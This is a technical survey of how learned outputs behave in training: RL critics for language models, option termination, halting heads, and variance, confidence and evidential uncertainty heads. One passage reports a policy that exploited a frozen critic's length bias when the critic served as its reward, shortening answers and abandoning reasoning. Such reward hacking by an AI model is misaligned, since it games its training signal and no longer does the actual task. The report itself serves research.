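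When PPO trains a language model to solve maths problems, the state is the problem plus the text so far, and each new token is an action. The reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, without discounting. The value of an unfinished answer is then the probability that the model will get the problem right from there. Few designated variables have a clearer meaning. Developers can check the value head's estimate by letting the model finish the same answer many times and counting how often it is correct.

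*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) compared the critic's value estimates for a 7-billion-parameter maths model with a ground truth based on 256 continuations from each reasoning step. The share of estimates within 0.05 of the ground truth rose during training, but only to about 65%. The critic gave high values to some hopeless positions and low values to some promising ones. Its errors were also larger later in the reasoning, perhaps because early steps resemble the training data more closely.

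In another test, the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did this only slightly more often than the 20% expected by chance. Yet the critic had passed the standard check, with an explained variance (the share of the variation in outcomes that its predictions account for) between 0.7 and 0.9.

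These results are compatible, because a critic can reach a high explained variance just by recognising which problems are hard. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that outputs the correct rate for each problem leaves a variance of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 unexplained, out of a total of 0.25. Its explained variance is 0.81, even though it gives every step in a solution the same value.

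*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in newer models. The critic's value moved in the same direction as the true probability of success 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end. In one answer, the model wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution, and its probability of success fell by 0.992 while the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

### Dropping the critic and bringing it back

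Such results made critics look like a poor investment. A critic is typically as large as the language model it helps to train, and for a 7-billion-parameter model, Kazemnejad and colleagues put its memory needs at 112 gigabytes. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without one. It samples a group of answers to the same problem and calculates the advantage of each from the group's rewards:

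Â = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

After DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1, most open-source developers stopped using critics, which also removed the readable estimate of success. The models learned to reason well without it, but every token in an answer now receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to the key insight or to a mistake.

More accurate values can improve training. VinePPO replaces the critic by sampling new continuations from each step, nine by default, and using the share that succeed as the value. It outperformed PPO and GRPO on two sets of maths problems, and reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time, though each update took longer.

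To reduce the computing resources that critics need, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, trained a language model with two much smaller critics and averaged their estimates. Two critics that start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same data behave almost identically, so the researchers trained each one on a different half of the answers to every problem. Compared with ordinary PPO, the method improved accuracy by more than 6% for a model with 4 billion parameters and by about 3% for models with 8 and 14 billion, and it used about 20% less memory.

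Averaging the two estimates worked better than taking the lower one, which is the usual remedy for maximisation bias. Liu and colleagues infer that overestimation is not a dominant problem here, which is consistent with a policy that never directly maximises its critic. But their main evidence is the language model's test accuracy, which doesn't establish how accurate the critics were.

Wang and colleagues changed how the critic computes its values. By Bayes' rule, each new token changes the log-odds of success by

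log [P(token | the answer will be right) / P(token | the answer will be wrong)].

If a token is twice as likely in answers that will succeed as in those that will fail, it doubles the odds of success, for example from 1:1 to 2:1. The critic therefore outputs one number per token and adds the numbers up, instead of estimating each value afresh. Average maths scores for two models were 7.0 and 8.4 percentage points higher than with PPO. But in a controlled comparison, the new critic got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic with the same loss. A critic can evidently improve training substantially while giving almost no help in finding which step went wrong.

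Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, combine several stabilising measures, such as keeping values within the possible range of rewards. Training with their critic matched or beat a group baseline while sampling only one answer per problem. The critic also has access to the reference answer or marking scheme, which the policy doesn't. This is legitimate for a baseline because hidden information adds no bias if it is independent of the current action given the state. But the critic's output then depends on information the language model lacks, so it would be a mistake to read it as the model's own expectation. *S3AC* (2026) reports training with a critic at 397 billion parameters.

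How much a critic helps depends largely on how much data each update uses. Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs. PPO generally performed better with small batches, because its critic reduced noise. With larger batches, noise mattered less, and GRPO matched PPO and often outperformed the versions that relied most on the critic. For language models learning command-line tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512 and used about a quarter of the computing time. At 2,048 attempts per update, the two methods performed equally well.

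### The same critic as a baseline and as a reward

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, trained a critic for longer and found that it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of up to 0.96. The AUC was already 0.958 after only 256 tokens, largely because the critic distinguished hard problems from easy ones. Its ability to rank different attempts at the same problem started near chance and reached 0.84 after 4,096 tokens. But its outputs were not reliable probabilities. Across nine versions of the critic, the best cut-off between right and wrong answers ranged from 0.46 to 1.08, even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

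The researchers then froze the critic and used its score for the finished answer as the reward, without checking whether the answer was correct. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, the critic gave longer ones lower scores. This flaw had done little harm while the critic was a baseline, but the policy exploited it once the score was the reward. Within 100 updates, the policy's answers became 73% shorter, and it stopped reasoning.

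Correcting the scores for length helped only temporarily. Accuracy on a set of competition problems rose to 29.2%, above the 25.0% that PPO reached with real correctness rewards, but later declined as the policy exploited the remaining bias. Training became stable when Li and colleagues also converted the corrected score to pass or fail, so that raising it further above the threshold earned no extra reward. Average accuracy over four test sets was then 41.1%, compared with 41.8% for PPO with real rewards and 40.0% before this stage of training.

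The frozen critic's ranking of answers stayed about as accurate as before in the stable runs. It became significantly worse only in a run that used the continuous score, where the policy drifted towards answers that almost never finished. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to these answers no longer resembling those the critic had learned from.

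## Outputs that say a subgoal or computation is finished

A critic's estimates can also train a readable output that marks when a behaviour has ended. A robot crossing a building might have one routine for reaching the door of a room and another for following a corridor, and it needs a way to decide when to switch. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh formalised such routines in 1999 as options. An option has a set of states where it can start, its own policy, and a termination function β(s), which gives the probability that the option ends on reaching state s. A higher-level policy then picks the next option.

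When a designer writes the termination rule for an option that takes the robot to a door, we can safely read a high termination probability β as "subgoal done". If β is learned instead, whether that reading is safe depends on what training rewards.

### Termination trained on reward

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, trained options entirely from the task's reward. The designer chooses only how many options there are. Write Q(s, o) for the value of continuing with option o in state s, and V(s) for the value of choosing an option afresh. On reaching s, the agent can expect a return of

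U = (1 − β) Q(s, o) + β V(s).

A small increase in β changes U in proportion to V(s) − Q(s, o), so training raises β wherever this difference is positive. Suppose the best option in some state is worth 10 and the running option is worth 9.9. If the higher-level policy picks the best option, V is 10, the difference is +0.1, and training makes termination more likely. This can happen even when the robot is in the middle of the room, far from the door, because the calculation doesn't include a subgoal.

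*When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) also points out that the update never lowers β when V is the value of the best option, because V − Q is then never negative. *The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) notes that another option often looks better only because the value estimates are noisy. If four options are equally good and their errors are independent, the running option fails to rank highest three times out of four, and β rises each time.

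The agent incurs no penalty for ending an option, since it can choose the same one again immediately. Bacon and colleagues note that single actions can in theory solve any task of this kind, so maximising reward does not favour options that last. In a small maze of four rooms, their agents tended to end options near doorways, which a person might well pick as subgoals. On Atari games, however, options became shorter during training, and the researchers had to add a margin of 0.01 in favour of the option already running.

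*When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) found that without such a correction, the termination probability β on Atari quickly rose to 100%, so every option lasted one step. The agent still acts on β, but an output stuck at 1 has no mutual information with anything, including whether a subgoal has been reached. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) still found the problem in the standard version, whose options lasted 1.46 steps on average after training in a four-room maze. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) applies the same termination update to mixture-of-experts models, which are large networks that use only some of their parts at a time.

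### Charging for each termination

Harb and colleagues penalized the agent for ending an option, reasoning that choosing a new option takes computation while following the current one takes little. They called this penalty, η, the deliberation cost. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, its expected discounted length is 1/(1 − γκ), and the penalty is spread over that length. With γ = 0.99, the penalty per step is η for an option that always ends after one step and about 0.11η for an option with κ = 0.9.

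Training now raises β only where V − Q − η is positive. With η = 0.2, the earlier example gives 10 − 9.9 − 0.2 = −0.1, so training lowers β and the option tends to continue. It ends only where another option is better by more than 0.2.

In *Amidar*, an Atari game in which the player covers a grid while avoiding enemies, agents trained with the cost kept the same option for long stretches and ended it at certain intersections, which are sensible places to end a stage. β is high there because a different option has become clearly better, and that can happen when the agent hasn't completed anything.

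The table gives final scores when the cost affects the termination update but not the value estimates.

| Deliberation cost | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

In every game, a cost of 0.02 helped and a cost of 0.03 did worse than 0.02. When the cost also entered the value estimates, the scores followed no clear pattern. In *Asterix*, for example, a cost of 0.010 gave 700 points and 0.025 gave 8,700.

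The right cost depends on the scale of the rewards. If a game multiplied all its rewards by ten, the gap in the example would grow from 0.1 to 1, and a cost of 0.2 would no longer prevent termination. Ammoura and colleagues show why training for return can't choose the cost: a cost can only subtract from the return, so training drives it to zero.

They instead train the cost to match the gap in value between the running option and its best alternative, with a stop-gradient on that target. If the running option is worth 10 and the next best is worth 9.9, the target is 0.1. If the running option is not the best, the target is zero and nothing discourages termination. The table shows their results in the four-room maze.

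| Deliberation cost | Average option length (steps) | Steps to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46 | 26.6 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 2.33 | 30.2 |
| Shrinks as the option lasts longer | 27.28 | 68.7 |
| Set by the value gap | 2.99 | 19.1 |

The longest options gave by far the slowest routes, so preventing collapse is not enough. In a game of steering a ball through obstacles, the value-gap agent reached a relocated goal in 52% of its first ten attempts, compared with 18% for an agent with a fixed cost, though results varied widely between runs. The value-gap agent's β seems a reasonable guide to when switching is worthwhile. But Ammoura and colleagues caution that the maze results don't show that the options have acquired distinct meanings, which they would need before β could be read as "subgoal done".

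Liu and Jing tested whether learned termination contributes anything by comparing ordinary option-critic agents with agents forced to end their option at every step. On a shortest-path version of the maze, both kinds needed about 963 steps with one option. With eight options, the ordinary agents needed 117 steps and the forced ones 123, a difference within the margin of error. When the only reward was for reaching the goal, learned termination reduced the number of steps by 12% to 24% with two options but increased it by 11% to 37% with eight. Learned termination can do harm by blocking exploration, because β stays low while the running option looks best, and the higher-level policy then cannot try an option that currently looks worse.

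Extra options instead helped by giving the agent more chances to learn a correct action in each state. Each option's policy settled on the first action that looked good, which was the wrong one in about 60% of states. Adding options did not make any single option more accurate, but the share of states in which every option was wrong fell from 59% to 4%. When Liu and Jing added random exploration halfway through training, a single option needed 55 steps on average instead of 307. Better performance with more options was therefore poor evidence that the agent had learned meaningful stages.

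### Termination trained for predictable end states

Liu and Jing call the existing remedies stopgaps, because they hold β away from 1 without removing the reason it rises. This is fair to the deliberation cost, but less so to the Termination Critic, which takes reward out of termination training altogether. Harutyunyan and colleagues train β to minimise

H(X | o),

the uncertainty about the state X in which option o will end. An option that ends equally often in four different places has an uncertainty of two bits, and one that always ends at the same doorway has none. The options' internal policies still learn from reward.

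To do this, the agent learns a model of where each option ends from each state. Suppose an option ends at a doorway 60% of the time and at one spot in the middle of the room 5% of the time. After a run that passes through that spot and ends at the doorway, the main term of the update for the spot is ln 0.05 − ln 0.6 = −2.5, so β falls there. A second term accounts for where the run started.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method in the four-room maze with a goal that moved every 20 episodes. High termination probabilities were concentrated in small areas, though not always in a single one. Option-critic agents with a deliberation cost tended to learn a termination probability β of 0 everywhere or 1 everywhere, and they performed worse throughout training. Options with predictable endings also generally sped up planning routes to new goals, whereas options learned with a deliberation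 cost were hardly more useful than single actions.

A high β now consistently means that the agent has reached a place where this option usually ends. *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) adds that the options are robust to the reward structure because the objective doesn't depend on state values. But no one has chosen where the option ends. Any single end state satisfies the objective equally well, and in a small test, which state it ended in depended on how often the option visited a state and on β's starting values. A person would have to watch the agent to learn its subgoals. An option that never ended would also trivially satisfy the objective. This did not happen in the experiments, but Harutyunyan and colleagues have no general guarantee against it.

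### Halting heads trained on the cost of time

Networks that vary how long they compute need a similar output. They apply the same layers repeatedly, and a halting head determines after each round whether to stop. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) lists adaptive computation time and PonderNet among the predecessors of current designs. Alex Graves introduced adaptive computation time in 2016, with a loss penalty for each extra step. PonderNet followed in 2021, with a loss that instead pushes the distribution of step counts towards a preset one.

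A penalty on time teaches a network to stop when another step would lower the task loss by less than the penalty for that step. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 per step. If one more step would lower the loss on a puzzle from 0.30 to 0.10, the network should continue. If the puzzle is too hard for it and the loss would only fall from 2.00 to 1.98, it should stop, although its answer is almost certainly wrong. "Finished" then means that more computation would reduce the loss too little to justify the penalty. Graves found the results quite sensitive to the size of the penalty, much as option length is sensitive to the deliberation cost.

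Designers can also add a preference for speed after training. *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026) describes a compact language model that stops when its "halt" score exceeds its "continue" score. When in use, the model adds a fixed 0.35 to the halt score, so it can stop even when the continue score was originally higher.

### Halting heads trained on whether the answer is right

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small network for puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes, is trained with no explicit penalty for time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, run it in segments, usually up to 16, each producing a complete answer. After each segment, a head outputs two values between 0 and 1, one for halting and one for continuing. The target for the halt value is 1 if the current answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. The target for the continue value is the higher of the two values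 after the next segment.

Training scores the halt value against the outcome with a proper scoring rule, so the loss is lowest when the value equals the probability that the current answer is right. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise describes it as approximating the expected quality of the solution. The decision to stop is less informative, because the network stops when the halt value exceeds the continue value, even if the two are only 0.05 and 0.04. Someone who sees only that the network has stopped might therefore trust an answer that they would doubt if they saw the halt value.

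On a large set of Sudoku puzzles, Wang and colleagues found that adaptive stopping was about as accurate as always running the maximum number of segments, and used far fewer. But the standard evaluation runs every segment and ignores the head's output, which therefore goes unused, like the side head's "bone spur" score. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) objects that running every segment wastes steps on puzzles the network has already solved, and tests stopping rules with various thresholds.

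The head does affect training, where it determines when to replace a puzzle with a new one. On Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles, this happened after fewer than two segments on average. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, an independent analysis by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, found that training the model to refine its answer over several segments raised accuracy from 19% to 39%. The model's two-speed design added only about 3 percentage points over an ordinary network.

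In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced the design with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model, and dropped the continue value. Training moves on from a puzzle when the estimated probability of a correct answer exceeds 0.5. Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme was 87.4% with the halt value alone and 86.1% with both values, a difference Jolicoeur-Martineau does not consider significant. Dropping the continue value also saves an extra pass through the network at every training step. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reports that the halt value alone also performed about as well as both values in a successor that can produce several different answers.

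Removing early stopping made the Tiny Recursive Model significantly worse on new puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes this to training spending too long on the same examples. The ablation shows that the halting head helps allocate training time, but it doesn't measure how accurate the halt value is. *Resample the Answer* (2026) notes that the model's standard evaluation also switches the head off.

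*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* reports better evidence of accuracy. Its method runs several models on the same Sudoku and uses the answer from whichever halts first. This reached 97% on Sudoku-Extreme, and a version that needs less compute, with four parallel states inside one model, reached 96.9%. If halting time were unrelated to correctness, the first model to halt would be no more likely to be right than one picked at random.

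Sudoku is a favourable case because the clues and the completed grid are enough to check an answer. In ARC-AGI, the network has to infer a rule from a few examples, and a neat grid may follow the wrong rule. The head also learns only from training puzzles. With about a thousand of them, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model tends to overfit quickly, so it may solve nearly all of them but still fail on many new ones. A head that has mostly seen correct answers could then be overconfident on new puzzles, even though it was trained to predict correctness.

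## Variance and confidence outputs in supervised networks

Training can score a halting head on whether an answer was exactly right, but a numerical prediction, such as a house price, is nearly always slightly wrong, and people need to know by how much. Networks that predict numbers often have a second output for the variance, the expected squared distance between the prediction and the outcome. Classifiers can have an extra output for confidence, or for uncertainty about their own probabilities. The training data contain no labels for any of these outputs. A data set lists the price of each house but not the right variance, so the network has to learn the variance through a loss on the prices.

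### The gradient of a variance head

In the standard design, which Nix and Weigend proposed in 1994, the network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each input. The loss is the negative log-probability of the outcome y under a bell curve with that mean and variance. Apart from a constant, this is

loss = ½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / 2σ².

For any given error, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error. The true mean and variance give the best expected loss, so the rule is proper, but gradient training may not get there. The gradient on the mean is the error divided by the predicted variance:

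(μ − y) / σ².

Suppose the predicted mean for a hard example is off by 2. With a variance of 1, the loss and the size of the gradient with respect to the mean are both 2. Raising the variance to 4 treats the example as noisy, which lowers the loss to 1.19 and cuts that gradient to 0.5. Correcting the mean instead would lower the loss to 0, even with the variance still at 1, but the gradient driving that correction is now only a quarter as large.

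*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) describes the result as "rich get richer". If each variance matches the squared error, an example with an error of 0.1 has a gradient of 10, while one with an error of 2 has a gradient of 0.5. With an ordinary squared-error loss, the gradients would be 0.1 and 2. Training therefore concentrates on examples that the network already predicts well, and the others have little effect.

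The simplest demonstration used a sine curve with very little noise. A network trained on squared error alone found the best fit in about 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian loss, the network still had not learned part of the curve after 10 million. Early in training, it had fitted roughly a straight line and raised the variance to match the errors. Errors above and below the line balanced, so training did little to bend it. Where the fit improved, the variance shrank and the gradients grew, so the rest of the curve fell further behind. The high variance in the unlearned part was an accurate estimate of the network's own error, but it would have been wrong to read it as noise in the data.

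The same thing happened when networks learned to predict how an object would move after a robot's action. Networks trained with the Gaussian loss predicted easy cases very accurately and assigned high variances to a long tail of hard ones. Seitzer and colleagues found that these hard cases were the most important to predict, because they involved non-trivial physical interactions.

### Reweighting the loss

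Seitzer and colleagues multiply each example's loss by σ²ᵝ, with a stop-gradient so that the network can't lower the loss by shrinking this weight. The gradient on the mean becomes

(μ − y) / σ²⁻²ᵝ.

If β = 0, this is the original loss. If β = 1, the variance no longer affects the mean's gradient, which is the same as for squared error. In the example with an error of 2 and a variance of 4, the gradient is 0.5 with β = 0, 1 with β = 0.5 and 2 with β = 1.

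The table gives each loss's average prediction error (root mean square) on two motion-prediction tasks, and shows on how many of 12 standard regression data sets it was statistically tied for the most accurate.

| Training loss | Sliding object | Robot arm moving an object | Tied for most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.0192 | 0.00163 | 5 of 12 |
| Reweighted, β = 0.5 | 0.0064 | 0.00096 | 7 of 12 |
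| Squared error, no variance | 0.0068 | 0.00103 | 12 of 12 |

The reweighted loss removed most of the damage, but adding a variance output still reduced accuracy somewhat on the 12 data sets. Seitzer and colleagues don't claim that one value of β suits every task. Giving less weight to examples that really are noisy is useful because it keeps the network from using its capacity to fit noise. But the loss provides no way to distinguish these examples from ones that are merely hard to learn, so the designer has to choose β.

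### Stop-gradient as a remedy

Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, remove all of the variance head's influence on the mean. They call a network "faithful", in a narrower sense than usual, if adding a variance head and retraining does not make its mean less accurate. Their method multiplies the mean's gradient by the variance, which cancels the division by the variance and leaves the plain error. It also puts a stop-gradient between the variance head and the layers it shares with the mean head.

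With both changes, the shared layers and the mean head receive the same updates as they would in a network without a variance head. Comparing the two gradients proves this. The table shows prediction errors on two of the eleven data sets, scaled so that always guessing the average would give an error of 1.

| Training method | Naval data | Yacht data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean only | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Gaussian loss | 0.533 | 0.657 |
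| Rescaled gradient only | 0.207 | 0.135 |
| Stop-gradient only | 0.581 | 0.454 |
| Both changes | 0.025 | 0.023 |

A stop-gradient alone did not help on the naval data, because the mean's gradient was still divided by the variance. Blocking one path from a loss to the shared layers is not enough if the readable variable also scales the gradient on another path.

Stirn and colleagues report that their method also had the best variance calibration, or tied for it, on eight of the eleven data sets. That count leaves out any network whose mean had become less accurate. With those networks included, the ordinary Gaussian loss had a lower calibration error than the new method on five of the eleven. A network can estimate its errors well while making errors that it could have avoided, so good variance calibration doesn't rule out the failure that Seitzer and colleagues found.

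The guarantee also prevents the mean from being better than it would be without a variance head. The reweighted loss occasionally did produce a better mean than that, for example on data about the effectiveness of a gene-silencing tool.

Even after these repairs, the variance reflects more than noise. Stirn and colleagues trained networks to compress and reconstruct clean images of digits. Most of the networks predicted high variances along the edges of the digits, where compression loses detail, although the images had no added noise. The researchers then added noise in a known pattern, trained a second network, and recovered the pattern by subtracting the clean-image network's variances from the new network's. This works well for isolating noise, but it requires a clean version of the data, such as averages over repeated experiments.

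### A confidence head that trades confidence for hints

For classifiers, DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, proposed a confidence head inspired by an exam in which students can ask for hints at the cost of a few marks. The network outputs class probabilities and a confidence c between 0 and 1. During training, the method mixes the correct answer into the probabilities. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, the loss uses

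p′ = cp + (1 − c)

in its place. Low confidence therefore brings p′ close to 1. To stop the network from setting c to 0 every time, the loss charges for hints at a price λ:

loss = −ln p′ − λ ln c.

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives the confidence with the lowest loss on a given training example:

c = λ / ((1 + λ)(1 − p)), or 1 if this is greater than 1.

| Probability of the correct class (p) | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
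|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The confidence that minimizes the loss rises with p, the probability the network gives the correct class, so the output can rank examples by difficulty. But its values depend heavily on the penalty weight λ. With λ = 1, the confidence is 1 when p is only 0.5, and it never falls below 0.5, even when p is 0.

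Keeping the hint penalty's weight λ fixed caused a problem in practice. As the network learned its training images, c often converged to 1 for all of them, as expected from the formula once p exceeds 1/(1 + λ) for every image. DeVries and Taylor therefore set a budget, a target for the average of −ln c, and adjust λ during training. They raise λ when the network uses more hints than the budget allows and lower it when the network uses fewer.

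The budget largely determines how confident the network appears. With DeVries and Taylor's usual budget of 0.3, training pushes the geometric mean of the confidences towards e⁻⁰·³, or 0.74, whether the network is right 60% or 99% of the time. Suppose the confidence is 1 on easy examples, so the whole budget goes to the hard ones. Confidence on the hard examples will be about e⁻³, or 0.05, if they make up a tenth of the data, and about e⁻⁰·⁶, or 0.55, if they make up half. When DeVries and Taylor added increasing noise to artificial data and kept the budget fixed, the lowest confidences did rise. They chose 0.3 because it put the best cut-off for detecting unfamiliar images near 0.5, which users would find intuitive.

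Hints also weaken learning, much as a high variance does. With p = 0.1 and no hints, the loss has a slope of 10 with respect to p. With λ = 0.1 and the best confidence, the slope is only 0.11. DeVries and Taylor found that networks relied on hints instead of learning complex boundaries between classes, so they gave hints on only half of the examples. The opposite problem arose when a network classified every training image correctly. The budget still had to be met, so the confidence fell on images that should have been easy. Cropping, flipping and partly masking the images kept enough of them difficult.

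With these fixes, the confidence head detected unfamiliar images better than the ordinary method, which uses the highest class probability. Three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had to separate its test images from images of other kinds. With the cut-off set to accept 95% of the familiar images, the ordinary method also accepted 36–42% of the unfamiliar ones, while the confidence head accepted 19–29%. Classification accuracy hardly changed.

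*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) still includes the confidence head among the methods it compares. According to the paper, networks receive no hints after training, and the class prediction then comes from the ordinary output alone, so the confidence doesn't affect the answer. It can help decide which answers a person should check, but a confidence of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of being right.

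### Evidential networks

A probability of 0.5 can reflect knowledge or ignorance. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times may say 0.5 because they know it is fair, while someone who has never tossed it may say 0.5 because they know nothing about it. More tosses would help only the second person. Researchers call uncertainty that more data could remove "epistemic" and the randomness that remains "aleatoric".

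Evidential networks are meant to report both in a single pass. Instead of one set of class probabilities, they output a distribution over possible sets, usually a Dirichlet distribution. In the common version, which Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, the network gives each of K classes an amount of evidence eₖ ≥ 0. Then

αₖ = eₖ + 1, S = α₁ + … + α_K,

probability of class k = αₖ/S, uncertainty u = K/S.

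With two classes and no evidence, both probabilities are 0.5 and u is 1. Evidence of 3 and 1 gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, with u = 0.33. Evidence of 39 and 19 gives the same probabilities, but u is 0.03. The evidence looks like a count of similar cases seen in training, so a reader would expect u to fall as the training set grows.

### Why outcomes don't reward honest uncertainty

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) argues that the usual losses do not reward a network for faithfully reporting its epistemic uncertainty, expressed as a distribution over possible probabilities. Tosses of a coin show how often it lands heads, so a proper score can reward the right probability. But the coin has only one true probability, so the data contain no sample of true probabilities against which a loss could compare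 the reported distribution.

Many evidential losses draw a probability θ from the network's distribution, score it against the outcome, and average over all such draws. With the Brier score, the average is

(m − y)² + v,

where m is the mean of the distribution and v is its variance. Any spread adds to the loss, so the best choice is always v = 0. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the loss is lowest for a report of exactly 0.7 with no uncertainty, just as it is after 7,000 heads in 10,000. Bengs and colleagues prove the same for every convex score, including the log score.

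Designers therefore add a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from a uniform distribution. This keeps some uncertainty in the output, but λ now determines how much. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out exactly what several popular versions of the loss aim for:

αₖ = 1 + (true probability of class k)/λ.

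For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, λ = 0.1 gives α values of 8 and 4 and a reported uncertainty u of 0.17. With λ = 0.01, the α values are 71 and 31, and u is 0.02. The number of tosses doesn't appear in the formula. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, the data eventually outweigh the prior, but here the penalty applies to every training example, so it grows as fast as the data. A designer could lower λ for larger data sets, but as Bengs and colleagues point out, the reported uncertainty would still come from outside the network.

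Shen and colleagues also found a mistake in the 2022 paper. Two of its three theorems concern the penalised loss, and their proofs treat the entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point as 0, when it is minus infinity. After correction, the theorem about small values of λ no longer holds. The theorem about large values holds in a stronger form, which strengthens the main objection, because the formula shows that for any positive λ, some uncertainty remains even with unlimited data.

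The simulation in the 2022 paper supports the argument less strongly. It computed the best distribution for 10 to 100,000 coin tosses. With λ at or near zero, the reported uncertainty was zero for every sample size, as the argument predicts. But with larger values, the uncertainty fell steadily as the number of tosses grew, and 100 tosses with λ = 0.1 gave the same result as 10,000 with λ = 10. One would expect this pattern if the simulation applied the penalty once to the whole data set instead of to each toss.

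### Testing evidential uncertainty against retrained networks

A test of epistemic uncertainty has no true value to compare against, so it needs another standard. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, reason that a different training set would have produced a different network. They therefore train an ordinary classifier many times, each time on new data from the same source, and use the spread of its predictions as the reference. An evidential network trained on one of these data sets should output a similar spread.

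In the main experiment, the chance of a positive outcome varied between 0.5 and 0.9 along a single input. The experiment compared evidential networks trained on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples with a reference built from 100 ordinary networks. Without a penalty, the loss that averages scores over draws produced almost no spread, and the evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. With a penalty, the spread was wider but still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data. Varying λ from 0 to 0.5 did not clearly change the networks' distance from the reference.

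Some evidential networks use another loss, which averages the probabilities first and then scores the result. This loss depends only on the mean, so evidence of 3 and 1 receives the same score as evidence of 39 and 19. When Jürgens and colleagues trained 40 networks on the same data from different random starting points, the amount of evidence varied widely.

Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training data as a whole, which is close to how the hint budget works in a confidence head. Their theorem on penalised losses is fairly weak, since it shows only that the network will miss the reference for some value of λ and some input. The reference also depends on the choice of network and training method, and it can't reveal an error that all the retrained networks share. They accept that it isn't a ground truth. Still, if a network's uncertainty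 doesn't match the variation between retrained copies, it is hard to say what the size of that uncertainty measures.

In a more direct test on real images, Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on data sets of increasing size. Accuracy improved, but the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant.

### Ranking, retraining and recent replies

Evidential networks often detect unfamiliar inputs well. This is compatible with these results because detection requires only that unfamiliar inputs get higher uncertainty than familiar ones, and that ranking can be useful even when the size of u has no clear meaning. Shen and colleagues note that an existing detection method, which is not presented as a measure of uncertainty, trains networks towards almost the same goal: a large total output on familiar inputs and a small one on unfamiliar inputs. In their tests on CIFAR-10, lowering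 λ always improved detection, although it also reduced the networks' reported uncertainty about familiar images.

To give training a real target, Shen and colleagues train several classifiers on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) had extended the earlier objection by arguing that practically no proper score exists for distributions over probabilities. Shen and colleagues reply that this applies to losses computed only from outcomes, whereas their loss compares the network's distribution with the classifiers' predictions. The resulting uncertainty fell as the data grew, and the method was among the best at detecting both unfamiliar images and the network's own mistakes. Having to train the other classifiers first removes part of the original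 advantage, but the finished network still needs only one pass.

Work from 2026 mostly accepts the criticism and gives the output a more modest meaning. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) interpret the evidence as a number of imaginary observations in a Bayesian update. They argue that u can't describe uncertainty about the network's parameters, because those are fixed after training, and that it describes only the spread of the distribution this one network outputs. They acknowledge that u doesn't vanish with unlimited data. This makes the theory consistent, but users still can't learn from u whether more data would help.

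*Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) derives a new loss from Bayesian principles, adds a layer that keeps the evidence from growing too large, and reports better results than earlier evidential methods. But a Bayesian derivation isn't enough to meet the objection, because one of the losses that Shen and colleagues analysed also came from variational inference and had the same fixed target as the others.

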